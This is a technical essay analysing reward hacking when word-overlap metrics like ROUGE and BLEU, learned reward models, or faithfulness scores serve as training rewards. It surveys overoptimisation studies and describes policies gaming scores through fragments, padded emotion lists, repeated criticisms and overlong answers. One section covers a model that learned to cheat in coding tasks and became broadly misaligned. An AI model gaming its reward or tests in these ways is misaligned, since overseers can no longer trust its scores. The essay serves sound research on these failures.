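The highest-scoring of 64 samples has an exceptional score, but its quality is only half a standard deviation above average. It would beat a randomly chosen sample roughly 64% of the time, while the sample that is truly the best of the 64 would beat a new one 98% of the time. These figures are probably a little pessimistic because they treat each labeller's choice as the truth. Labellers make mistakes, so the score's correlation with actual quality should be somewhat above 0.22.

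Even so, the last column never goes down, because harder selection always brings some improvement as long as the correlation holds. Noise of this kind can explain why a large gain in ROUGE brings a disappointing gain in quality, but it can't explain a decline. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula. They observed declines, so either the noise was not of this simple kind or something else caused them.

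### Why the noise in overlap scores is so large

Most of the noise in an overlap score comes from the reference, because a question has many good answers and the reference writer happened to choose one wording. In the museum example, "In 2015" is a correct and complete answer, yet its ROUGE-1 F1 against "The museum closed in 2015" is 0.57, while the wrong answer "The museum closed in 1998" scores 0.80. If the reference writer had put "In 2015" instead, the ranking would be reversed. More references would reduce this noise, but many datasets have only one per question.

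Averaging also reduces the noise in the scores, so a metric can rank whole systems well and single answers badly. Suppose the correlation is still 0.22 and one system's answers are, on average, half a standard deviation better than another's. If we compare one answer from each, the better system's answer has the higher score only about 53% of the time. If we average the scores of 500 answers from each, the better system has the higher average about 96% of the time. So the near-perfect correlation that Papineni and colleagues found for whole systems is compatible with near-random judgements of individual sentences.

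Averaging cancels out scoring errors only if they are unrelated to the system being scored. If one system habitually uses wording close to the references, its advantage remains no matter how many answers we score.

Reinforcement learning also averages over thousands of answers. A policy mostly can't predict from the question whether a particular reference says "closed" or "shut", so errors from such word choices tend to cancel out over a long run. Predictable errors don't cancel, because if references tend to have a certain length or contain certain common words, every batch pushes the policy toward that length or those words. Unlike best-of-N selection, which exploits luck on each prompt separately, training exploits systematic errors in the score.

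### When the correlation breaks down

ROUGE's correlation of 0.22 applies to one kind of text. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, ROUGE did no better than chance, which means a correlation of zero, so picking the highest-ROUGE summary out of 64 would be no better than picking at random. For the learned reward models, 62% agreement gives a correlation of about 0.37 and an expected gain of 0.86 standard deviations from picking the highest-scoring summary out of 64.

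Optimisation can move a policy to texts where the correlation between score and quality has disappeared or turned negative. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, using a classification of Goodhart effects by Manheim and Garrabrant. In their example, longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model, so the model learns to reward length and continues to do so when answers have become far too long. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

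ROUGE has no training data, but the same idea applies. Lin checked it against human grades on summaries from the systems of the time, which generally wrote sentences. Among summaries that are more or less grammatical, sharing words with the reference is some evidence of covering the same facts. It is no longer evidence when the policy stops writing sentences. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so if the reference is "The museum closed in 2015", all 120 orderings of its words get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues describe this as compression, in which the evaluator maps many different outputs to one number and the policy is free to move among them.

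The correlation also depends on why the words are shared. Two good summaries of a race report both contain "11 races" and "2,000 laps" because both report the same facts. A policy can produce the words without reporting the facts, as in the Formula One summary that ended in fragments. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes this as a general weakness of early overlap rewards, which led models to write non-fluent text that maximised the score. Gehrmann reports that metrics based on meaning reduced the problem significantly, because strings of relevant words without fluent context no longer scored well.

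### Can any proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

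A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true reward. ROUGE-1 is hackable as a proxy for correctness, because a policy that always gave the wrong date in the reference's wording would score higher on it than one that always gave the right date in different words.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms strictly above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A reward can therefore safely omit something only if the omitted part can never outweigh the rest.

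The robot in this example makes fixed choices. For policies that choose at random, as language models do, Skalse and colleagues proved a stronger result, that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because policies can be mixed. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst one. Suppose also that a third policy has the same true reward as using the best policy for 70% of answers and the worst for the rest, but the same proxy reward as a 40% mixture. A 55% mixture then has a higher proxy reward than the third policy but a lower true reward, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy avoids this only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, which would make the rankings identical.

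A reward for support from the context is also hackable by this definition, since no support checker ranks answers exactly as a careful reader would. We therefore can't use the definition to choose between kinds of reward. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it arguably too strict, because it counts any pair of policies, including ones that training would never find. They also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

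Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), define reward hacking in a way that is closer to what developers worry about. A proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. This definition fits the experience with ROUGE better, because a score can be informative about a supervised model's output and still be a bad target.

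### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to trace how quality changes during optimisation, but this required far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people. They replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They kept a tenth of these for validation and trained smaller proxy models on the rest. Then they optimised policies against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

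They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-N, the divergence follows from the number of samples as $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or 3.17 for $N=64$. The gain in gold score fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

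The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ bends the curve down. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between quality's initial slope and the proxy score's slope to noise, and attribute $\beta$ mostly to the breakdown of the correlation. They fitted the best-of-N formula on data up to $N=1{,}000$, then confirmed that it predicted the results for $N=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

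It is much easier to lose the whole gain in quality with reinforcement learning than with best-of-N sampling. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 64 samples, it would take nearly 900,000 samples to bring it back to its starting level. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If quality peaked after 1,000 steps, it would fall back to its starting level after about 2,700.

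Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues also calculated that replacing the proxy with a freshly trained one at $k$ equal intervals would add $\beta d\log k$ to the final gold score, if the constants stayed the same throughout. Developers can't apply most of these remedies to ROUGE because it is a fixed formula with no parameters to enlarge or retrain. They are left with improving the references or stopping training early.

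None of these experiments used an overlap metric, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people. But the general shape of the curve has held up in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to human ones. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the data with half the error of a quadratic one. Correcting for length, the most obvious superficial feature, did not relieve overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

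More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how the peak depends on the amount of preference data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score reached at any $N$ up to 8,192. This peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That growth is very slow, since 500 times as much data raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, but the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$.

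Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that answer quality is normally distributed. It also implies that, whatever score is used, a policy with KL divergence $K$ from its starting point can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations of true quality. For the best of 64 samples, the limit is 2.5. Choosing by true quality would gain 2.3, while choosing by the ROUGE-like score in the illustration gains 0.5, so most of the divergence is wasted. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data they have. They leave tests with human raters and with actual policy training to future work.

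### When a KL penalty fails

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty, though they warn that this could be sensitive to their training settings.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even when the policy hardly moves. The paper treats the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and the outcome depends on how often the error is extremely large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy. When true quality is light-tailed, such policies can be no better than the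 initial one.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one answer in a million contains a glitch that earns a reward of 10,000. A policy that raises this rate to one in a thousand adds about 10 to its average reward without having to change the other 999 answers. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006, so with the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty would be about 0.0002.

BLEU, ROUGE and a support score between 0 and 1 can't fail in this way, because they never exceed 1. Changing one answer in a thousand can raise the average by at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents this failure. They also tested two open reward models, whose scores can in principle grow without limit, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails.

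Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality rise indefinitely. But this can't be the normal situation, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and quality are not independent. In one of their examples, the score is right on average at every level of quality, but only middling texts have any error. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from middling texts with lucky errors, so selecting harder never leads to excellent ones.

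Overlap scores violate independence even more directly. The fragments that raised ROUGE-L also made the summary unreadable, so the same change increased the error and reduced the quality.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

Training on a flawed reward may cause problems beyond bad summaries. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in the company's real coding environments, where it learned to cheat, and found that it became misaligned well beyond the coding tasks. The model had also been trained on synthetic documents, which makes it harder to know how much of the effect came from the reward alone.

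Later experiments have produced mixed evidence about how general this is. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five separate training runs per condition. Learning to hack the reward increased misalignment on other evaluations. Making the environment harder to hack reduced the effect, as did inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a forum post on an experiment that used only reinforcement learning, reports that the model learned several hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned.

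No one appears to have published a test of this with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward, and the coding results may not transfer. A program that fakes its test results is recognisably cheating, and human text often associates cheating with other bad conduct. A summary padded with likely words has few such associations, so there is less reason to expect that rewarding it would change how a model behaves elsewhere. This is a guess, but a fairly small experiment could test it by training one model on ROUGE and another on a constant reward, then running the same misalignment evaluations on both.

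## Do overlap rewards still fail with modern language models?

The network that produced "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." was trained only on news articles and their summaries. Modern language models are trained on far more text before reinforcement learning begins, and they rarely produce sentence fragments. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy samples, so it may no longer easily produce the fragments that raised ROUGE-L in 2017.

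The best evidence that overlap rewards have become safer comes from Chang and colleagues, who trained language models to follow instructions with BLEU as the reward. Their models did about as well as models trained with a learned reward model, and slightly better on some tests of factual accuracy.

### BLEU as a judge of chatbot answers

Before any training, Chang and colleagues checked how well BLEU predicts people's choices. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. The team took 889 pairs of answers, leaving out ties. Because the site has no reference answers, they had several language models write them. They counted BLEU as correct when it scored the user's chosen answer higher than the other.

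With five references per question, BLEU was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer and 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For a larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, the paper gives 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results, so it is unclear whether the larger model beat the smaller one. Whichever figure is correct, BLEU came within 3.4 percentage points of both models.

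This is much higher than the 57% agreement between ROUGE and OpenAI's labellers. By the conversion used in the previous section, 74.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 instead of 0.22, and quality accounts for about 47% of the variation in scores instead of 5%. But part of the improvement comes from the choice of pairs. Chatbot Arena compares different models, and one is often clearly better than the other. GRPO compares several answers from the same policy, which are usually much closer in quality, so BLEU probably agrees with people well under 74% of the time during training.

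Agreement depended heavily on the references. With a single reference from a strong model, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o, it was above 72%. With a reference from a model of half a billion parameters, it was 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a strong model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and agreement was only 69.5%. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched n-grams in long texts obscure the informative matches. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where people can write the same solution in many ways.

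In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the world population in 2000 in both Ukrainian and English. The answer with the higher BLEU score has the same language labels as the reference and the same figure, 6.1 (billion). BLEU can give a higher score to an answer that does what the user asked than to one that doesn't. The answers to the museum question were harder to separate with BLEU because the wrong one differed from the reference by a single word.

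### Training on BLEU

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from Tulu 3, an open collection of prompts with answers. People wrote 45.2% of these answers and language models wrote the rest. The team used the answers as references and kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores. They then trained the model with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, sampling eight answers for each prompt, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer.

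They did this with three open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All three were base models, which are trained to continue text but have little or no training in answering requests. Llama answered requests so poorly that the team first gave it supervised training on the whole pool. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same 5,000 prompts with supervised learning, with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, and (for Qwen) with random numbers as the reward. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four benchmarks, graded by an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini.

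| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own chat version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU came within 2.4 points of the reward model on both Qwen models and slightly beat it on Llama. The random reward, a control that the older work on image captions lacked, had almost no effect on the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU didn't come simply from running GRPO.

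The comparison with supervised training is less favourable to BLEU than the paper's main results suggest. GRPO needs 1,250 steps for one pass through 5,000 prompts, while supervised training needs far fewer, because GRPO fills most of each batch with multiple responses to the same prompts. When Chang and colleagues ran supervised training for 1,250 steps, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. They point out that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair. Still, the experiment is better evidence that BLEU rewards do no harm here than that they teach a model more from the references than simple imitation does.

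LLM judges tend to favour long answers, but this bias can't explain BLEU's scores. The supervised 7B model from the single pass wrote the longest answers, averaging 947 tokens, but scored lower than both the BLEU-trained model (686 tokens) and the one trained with the reward model (554 tokens).

The team also tested the three 7B models for factual accuracy with VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each and has a model decide whether the search results support it. The score combines the share of claims supported with a measure of whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

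| Questions | Supervised, one pass | Reward model | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |

BLEU's leads of two to four points are weak evidence because the checker is unreliable. One question asked the age of the oldest verified living person. All three models named Kane Tanaka but gave different birth dates, which the checker rightly rejected. In the BLEU-trained model's answer, however, it accepted the claim that she was the oldest living person and rejected the claim that she was still alive. It also gave opposite verdicts on two checks of whether she had lived through the Great Depression. None of these questions came with passages to answer from, so the test measured whether answers were true, as far as that can be checked on the web, and not whether they were faithful to a context.

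Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B models. They had not helped set up the task and didn't know which model had written which answer. One found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. Both figures count ties in favour of the BLEU-trained model, so the second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained model outright in the remaining 47.5%. With 120 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, and the two annotators agreed only moderately. The comparison rules out a collapse like the one in the Formula One summary, but it could easily miss a modest difference in either direction.

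Before this comparison, the team deleted the opening words of many answers because they would have revealed which model was which. The BLEU-trained 7B model began 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 3B model began 51.6% that way, although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. The models trained with the reward model similarly tended to open with "Sure!". Since BLEU could hardly have rewarded "Certainly!", Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. This would fit the peakiness effect that Choshen and colleagues described in translation models.

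### A less favourable result

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, although Yapei Chang, the first author of *BLEUBERI*, worked on both papers. They trained the chat versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 29,500 prompts, in separate runs with four different rewards:

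- ROUGE-L.
- BERTScore, which compares answer and reference through learned word vectors, so that a synonym counts as a near match.
- A general reward model with three billion parameters, which reads the question and the answer but no reference.
- PrefBERT, their own proposal, a model of only 150 million parameters. It reads the reference and the answer, and they trained it on about 19,000 graded answers to predict the grade.

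GPT-4 then scored answers to the test prompts from 1 to 5, and could see the reference as it did so. Four of the authors also graded answers to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. The table gives the results for the 3B model. The win rate estimates how often the human raters would prefer each model to the others. The win rates add up to 100% when a seventh, much larger model that is not shown is included.

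| Reward | GPT-4 score | Human score | Human win rate | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 12.6% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 17.1% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 16.4% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 17.4% | 258 |
| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 14.8% | 710 |
| Supervised training instead | 2.59 | 1.93 | 4.1% | 146 |

Training on ROUGE-L lowered the scores GPT-4 gave the 3B model. The 1.5B model's score fell more, from 3.21 to 2.62, and the share of its answers that scored 4 or higher fell from 39% to 9%. Training on ROUGE-L also nearly doubled the rate at which the 3B model repeated word pairs.

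The human raters did not confirm the decline. They scored the ROUGE-L model slightly above the starting model, and their win rate for it was nearly the same as for PrefBERT, although Li and colleagues write that annotators "strongly prefer" PrefBERT. Some of the human figures can't be right as printed, because PrefBERT's overall score of 3.36 is lower than its score on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). Our own averages across the datasets are 3.55 for PrefBERT, 3.27 for the starting model and 3.20 for ROUGE-L, which would make PrefBERT's advantage much clearer and turn ROUGE-L's small gain into a small loss. The human evidence is therefore consistent with ROUGE-L having had no effect on the 3B model. Nobody rated the 1.5B models.

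The worst case of reward hacking in the study involved the general reward model. Within 60 training steps, the policy trained with it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 scored its answers highest among the trained models, but human raters put them below the starting model's. The ROUGE-L reward, by contrast, rose by only 0.05 during training, so ROUGE-L failed here mainly because the policy learned very little from it.

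The ratings and rewards are weak evidence of whether the answers were true. When asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, for example, the PrefBERT-trained model described a technology entrepreneur, the starting model an actor in Malayalam films, and the larger Qwen model an actor and director in Kannada films. The paper praises the first answer for its depth but doesn't discuss whether any of the three is correct.

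### Same metric, opposite effects

The disagreement must come mostly from other differences between the experiments, not from BLEU being a better reward than ROUGE-L, because BERTScore helped in one study and hurt in the other. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, BERTScore raised the average of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to 44.2, about as much as BLEU did. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it lowered GPT-4's scores for both model sizes, and the 1.5B model's score fell even more than with ROUGE-L.

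The starting models are the most obvious difference. In an example from *BLEUBERI*, the prompt asks for headlines about a new source of renewable energy. The base model replied with an unrelated programming exercise and some stray Korean. After training on BLEU, it wrote four headlines. BLEU is adequate for ranking the second response above the first, with almost any reference. The models used by Li and colleagues already answered the question they were asked, so the reward had to distinguish between several reasonable answers, and word overlap is a much poorer guide for that.

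For each of the three models in the *BLEUBERI* table, the developer's chat version also scored higher than the BLEU-trained version. The paper therefore doesn't show that BLEU can improve a model that has already had its developer's full training.

The references differed too. Li and colleagues took theirs from Reddit users' replies to requests for simple explanations, answers by an early OpenAI model, and existing documents for which a language model had written a matching instruction. In one case the instruction is to explain how Venezuela raised its minimum wage, and the reference is a news report from a particular week. A policy cannot predict that report's wording, and probably cannot predict its facts either.

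Supervised training teaches the model to imitate the references, so its effect gives a rough measure of how good they are. Supervised training improved all three models in *BLEUBERI* and made both models in the other study much worse. In all five cases, training on an overlap score moved the judge's score in the same direction as supervised training on the same references. This makes sense because an overlap reward also pulls the policy towards the references, though less directly. Five cases from two studies don't establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, a short supervised run would be a quick way to find out whether a set of references is worth optimising towards.

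The choice of judge probably explains less. Both studies relied mainly on OpenAI models, but one gave GPT-4 the reference and told it to reward concise answers, while the other used GPT-4.1 mini to grade on standard benchmarks. If anything, showing the judge the reference should have favoured a model trained to produce answers that resemble references.

### Longer lists and repeated criticisms

In at least two experiments from 2026, policies exploited reference-based scores that compared meanings rather than n-grams. Comparing meanings ought to make gaming harder, but the policies learned to get more matches by producing more material.

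In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a short video and list the emotions of the person in it, without a fixed vocabulary. The reward compared the list with labels chosen by people and treated synonyms as the same emotion. Adding synonyms therefore did not lower the reward, while every additional word was another chance to match a label, so the model learned to write long lists of emotion words.

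To stop this, Lian and colleagues tried three penalties that reduce the reward whenever the model's list is longer than the list of correct labels. If the model lists six words and the correct list has three, the strictest penalty multiplies the reward by 1/4, the middle one by 1/2 and the mildest, which uses logarithms, by 0.61. All three prevented overlong lists, though the strictest also made the reward deteriorate during training. The test score was 68.39 without a penalty and 68.05 with the mildest one, compared with 62.84 for a supervised model trained on the same data, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning remained with that penalty.

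The unpenalised model had the best test score because the test used the same metric as the reward. The team found the padding only by looking at the lists.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, which studies models that grade other models. Such a grader reads two answers, criticises both and picks the better one. Rewarding only the correct choice is risky because a grader can guess right half the time even if its criticisms are worthless. They therefore added a reward for making the same points as a human critic, and used a language model to find the matches.

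Wang and colleagues first compared several ways of scoring the match on 49 hand-labelled criticisms. The most accurate version measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the grader had also made. It agreed with the labels 94% of the time. But when they trained on recall, the grader produced too many criticisms. Its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell, though they give no figures. Recall was a good measure of criticisms that had not been optimised for it, but it stopped working once training rewarded long-winded output.

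Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also counts how many of the grader's own points match. This worked for longer, but late in training the grader began to repeat the same criticism many times. Its reward for matching the human critic kept rising while it picked the better answer less often. Presumably the matching model gave credit for every copy, which BLEU's clipping rule would have prevented. They then instructed the matching model to check for repeated arguments first.

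The F1 reward was still worth having. The average accuracy of their 7B grader over seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 63.4% when they added it. (The paper prints 64.8%, which doesn't match its own seven scores.)

### Translating with a dictionary in the prompt

An overlap reward can even teach a model to make better use of its context. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate languages the models had hardly encountered. Each prompt contained a sentence to translate, a short description of the language, two dictionary entries for every word, three or five translated example sentences and, where available, two passages from a grammar book. The model reasoned step by step and then gave its translation.

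The reward was chrF, an F-score like ROUGE-L's but computed on short runs of characters instead of words. A word with the right stem and the wrong ending still earns partial credit, which suits languages with many word endings. The reward scored only the final translation and did not take the dictionary or the grammar into account.

The training data included four varieties of Romansh, which is spoken in Switzerland, and seven other languages. Šnajdr and colleagues tested the models on those four varieties, two other Romansh varieties and five unrelated languages that were not in the training data, such as Wolof and Guarani. The table gives average chrF scores, on a scale of 0 to 1, for Qwen3-4B with all the material in the prompt.

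| Training | Romansh, in training | Romansh, held out | Five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Supervised | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| chrF reward | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Supervised training did best on Romansh but made the model worse on the unseen languages. Training on chrF improved results on all three languages. The model can't have learned Wolof words from training data without any Wolof, so it had probably become better at using the material in the prompt.

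How much the model used each kind of material is less certain. Šnajdr and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models get little from the explanations in a grammar book and rely mostly on its example sentences. Some of the gain may also have come from learning to finish with a translation in the required format, since training started from a base model and any other output earned a reward of zero. The scores are also in chrF, the metric the model was trained on, so they are open to the same doubt as the BLEU gains of 2015.

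Still, overlap should work better here than on the museum question, because a dictionary largely determines which words a translation should contain, whereas the museum passage determined only the date. A model that looks up the words will therefore produce a translation closer to the reference than a model that makes them up.

### Which conditions seem to matter

Chang and colleagues tested the quality of references directly by training Qwen2.5-7B on its 1,000 hardest prompts several times, changing only the source of the references. The starting model's average was 34.3.

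| References | Average after training |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (people and language models) | 45.3 |
| Five references per prompt | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat version) | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

Nearly all of the benefit disappeared when Gemini's answers were the references. Gemini is one of the strongest models on the list, so the problem is probably length. Its answers to the prompts averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write no more than 512. Against a 670-token reference, BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score of a 300-token answer by 0.29 and that of a 512-token answer by 0.73. The policy could therefore more than double its reward by writing until it was cut off. I inferred this from the formula; Chang and colleagues didn't test it by shortening Gemini's answers.

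The correlation between how well each model's references predicted human choices and how well they worked in training was only 0.34. With just five models, that is hardly evidence of a relationship. A developer can't rely on agreement with human preferences to pick references, and would have to test them in training.

Prompt difficulty had a comparable effect. Training on 1,000 hard prompts, where the starting model had low BLEU scores, gave an average of 45.3. Random prompts gave 40.7, medium ones 38.8 and easy ones 33.4, slightly below the untrained model. GRPO may be partly responsible for the low score on easy prompts. On an easy prompt, all the sampled answers are probably acceptable and differ mainly in wording, so their BLEU scores are close together. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns these small differences into advantages as large as those on harder prompts, so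 the policy learns from noise.

None of these studies isolated the effect of the starting model. The argument that base models have more to gain from overlap rewards than chat models rests on comparing papers that also differ in their prompts and references. A fair test would train a base model and its chat version on the same overlap reward. The policies trained on BLEU, ROUGE-L or chrF also had at most eight billion parameters. Larger ones might be better at exploiting the reward, or might have fewer undesirable behaviours for it to reinforce.

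Only the emotion experiment directly tested length control, and there a mild penalty stopped the padding and did little harm. BLEU has a form of length control built in, through precision and the brevity penalty. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU needs both parts to predict human choices well, but they didn't train on either part alone.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the amount of training. The BLEU-trained models in the main experiment saw each prompt once, and Chang and colleagues say they did not fully explore training time. Five times as many prompts brought no improvement with BLEU (45.3 with 1,000 prompts and 44.6 with 5,000), while the reward model's result rose from 44.1 to 45.9. Differences this small could be chance, and the additional prompts were easier. But the grader that repeated its criticisms did so only in long runs, and Gao and colleagues found that quality can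 rise for a long time before it falls. A good result after one pass therefore doesn't show whether quality is still far from its peak or has just passed it. Finding out would require training on BLEU for several more passes and having people rate the answers at regular intervals.

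## How can an answer be scored against its context?

A context-based score needs no reference answer, so developers can use it on questions that nobody has answered yet. It is harder to compute than word overlap, because a passage can support a claim in completely different words, or contain all the claim's words without supporting it. A model therefore judges whether the passage supports the claim, and its mistakes affect the score.

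### Splitting the answer into claims

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, proposed a method for grading systems that search for passages and then answer from them. It uses two prompts. The first gives a language model the question and the answer and asks it to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second gives it the context and the statements and asks for a brief explanation of each, followed by a verdict of yes or no on whether the context supports it. Faithfulness is the supported share:

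$$F=\frac{\text{statements the context supports}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}$$

*MiniCheck* (2024), a paper on small models that check whether a source supports a claim, includes an example from an interview about airlines. One speaker says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. The other replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A language model summarised the exchange in one sentence that makes four claims.

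| Claim | Does the interview support it? |
|---|---|
| Some airlines argue that weather is beyond their control | yes |
| Some airlines argue that labour problems are beyond their control | yes |
| Experts disagree about weather | no |
| Experts disagree about labour problems | yes |

Three of the four claims have support, so the faithfulness score is 3/4, or 0.75.

The score depends on how the language model splits the sentence. If it had produced only two statements, one about what the airlines argue and one about what the experts dispute, the second would fail and the same sentence would score 0.5. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) inspected the intermediate steps and found that the evaluating model was inconsistent in this way, sometimes splitting a simple statement into several and sometimes leaving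 a complex one whole. The faithfulness score still broadly agreed with their experts' reading.

### What a score of 0.75 leaves out

Faithfulness is a form of precision, like the $p_n$ in BLEU, but it has no brevity penalty. An answer with only the first claim would score 1.0, higher than the full summary, although it leaves out the experts. Every claim also has the same weight, so an error in the one fact the user asked about lowers the score no more than an error in an aside. An answer such as "I don't know" makes no claims, so the formula gives 0/0 and the developer has to decide what score to give a refusal.

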